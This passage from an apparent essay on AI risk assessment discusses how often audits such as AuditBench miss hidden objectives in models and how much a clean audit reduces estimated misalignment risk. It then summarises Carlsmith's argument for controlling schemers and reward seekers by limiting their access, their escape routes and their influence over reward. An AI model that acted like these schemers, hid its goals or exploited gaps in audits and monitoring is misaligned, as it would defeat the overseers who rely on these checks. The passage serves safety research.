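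Current audits often miss hidden objectives in models known to have them. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest models and 22.2% for the hardest. At those rates, an audit that found nothing would lower a 5% probability that a model belongs to the misaligned category to between 2.5% and 3.9%, assuming that the auditor never raised a false alarm. Repeating the audit would help only to the extent that the second attempt could find what the first had missed.

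Some precautions don't require the assessor to decide whether misaligned dispositions differ in type or degree. Carlsmith points out that even a schemer can be safe in practice if developers control its abilities, options and incentives. They can keep a reward seeker away from the process that sets its reward, and prevent a schemer from escaping while still using its work. Restrictions on access would also limit the damage from a model that is merely careless. However, these restrictions make the model less useful, and Carlsmith adds that they work only as long as monitoring and security keep pace with its abilities.
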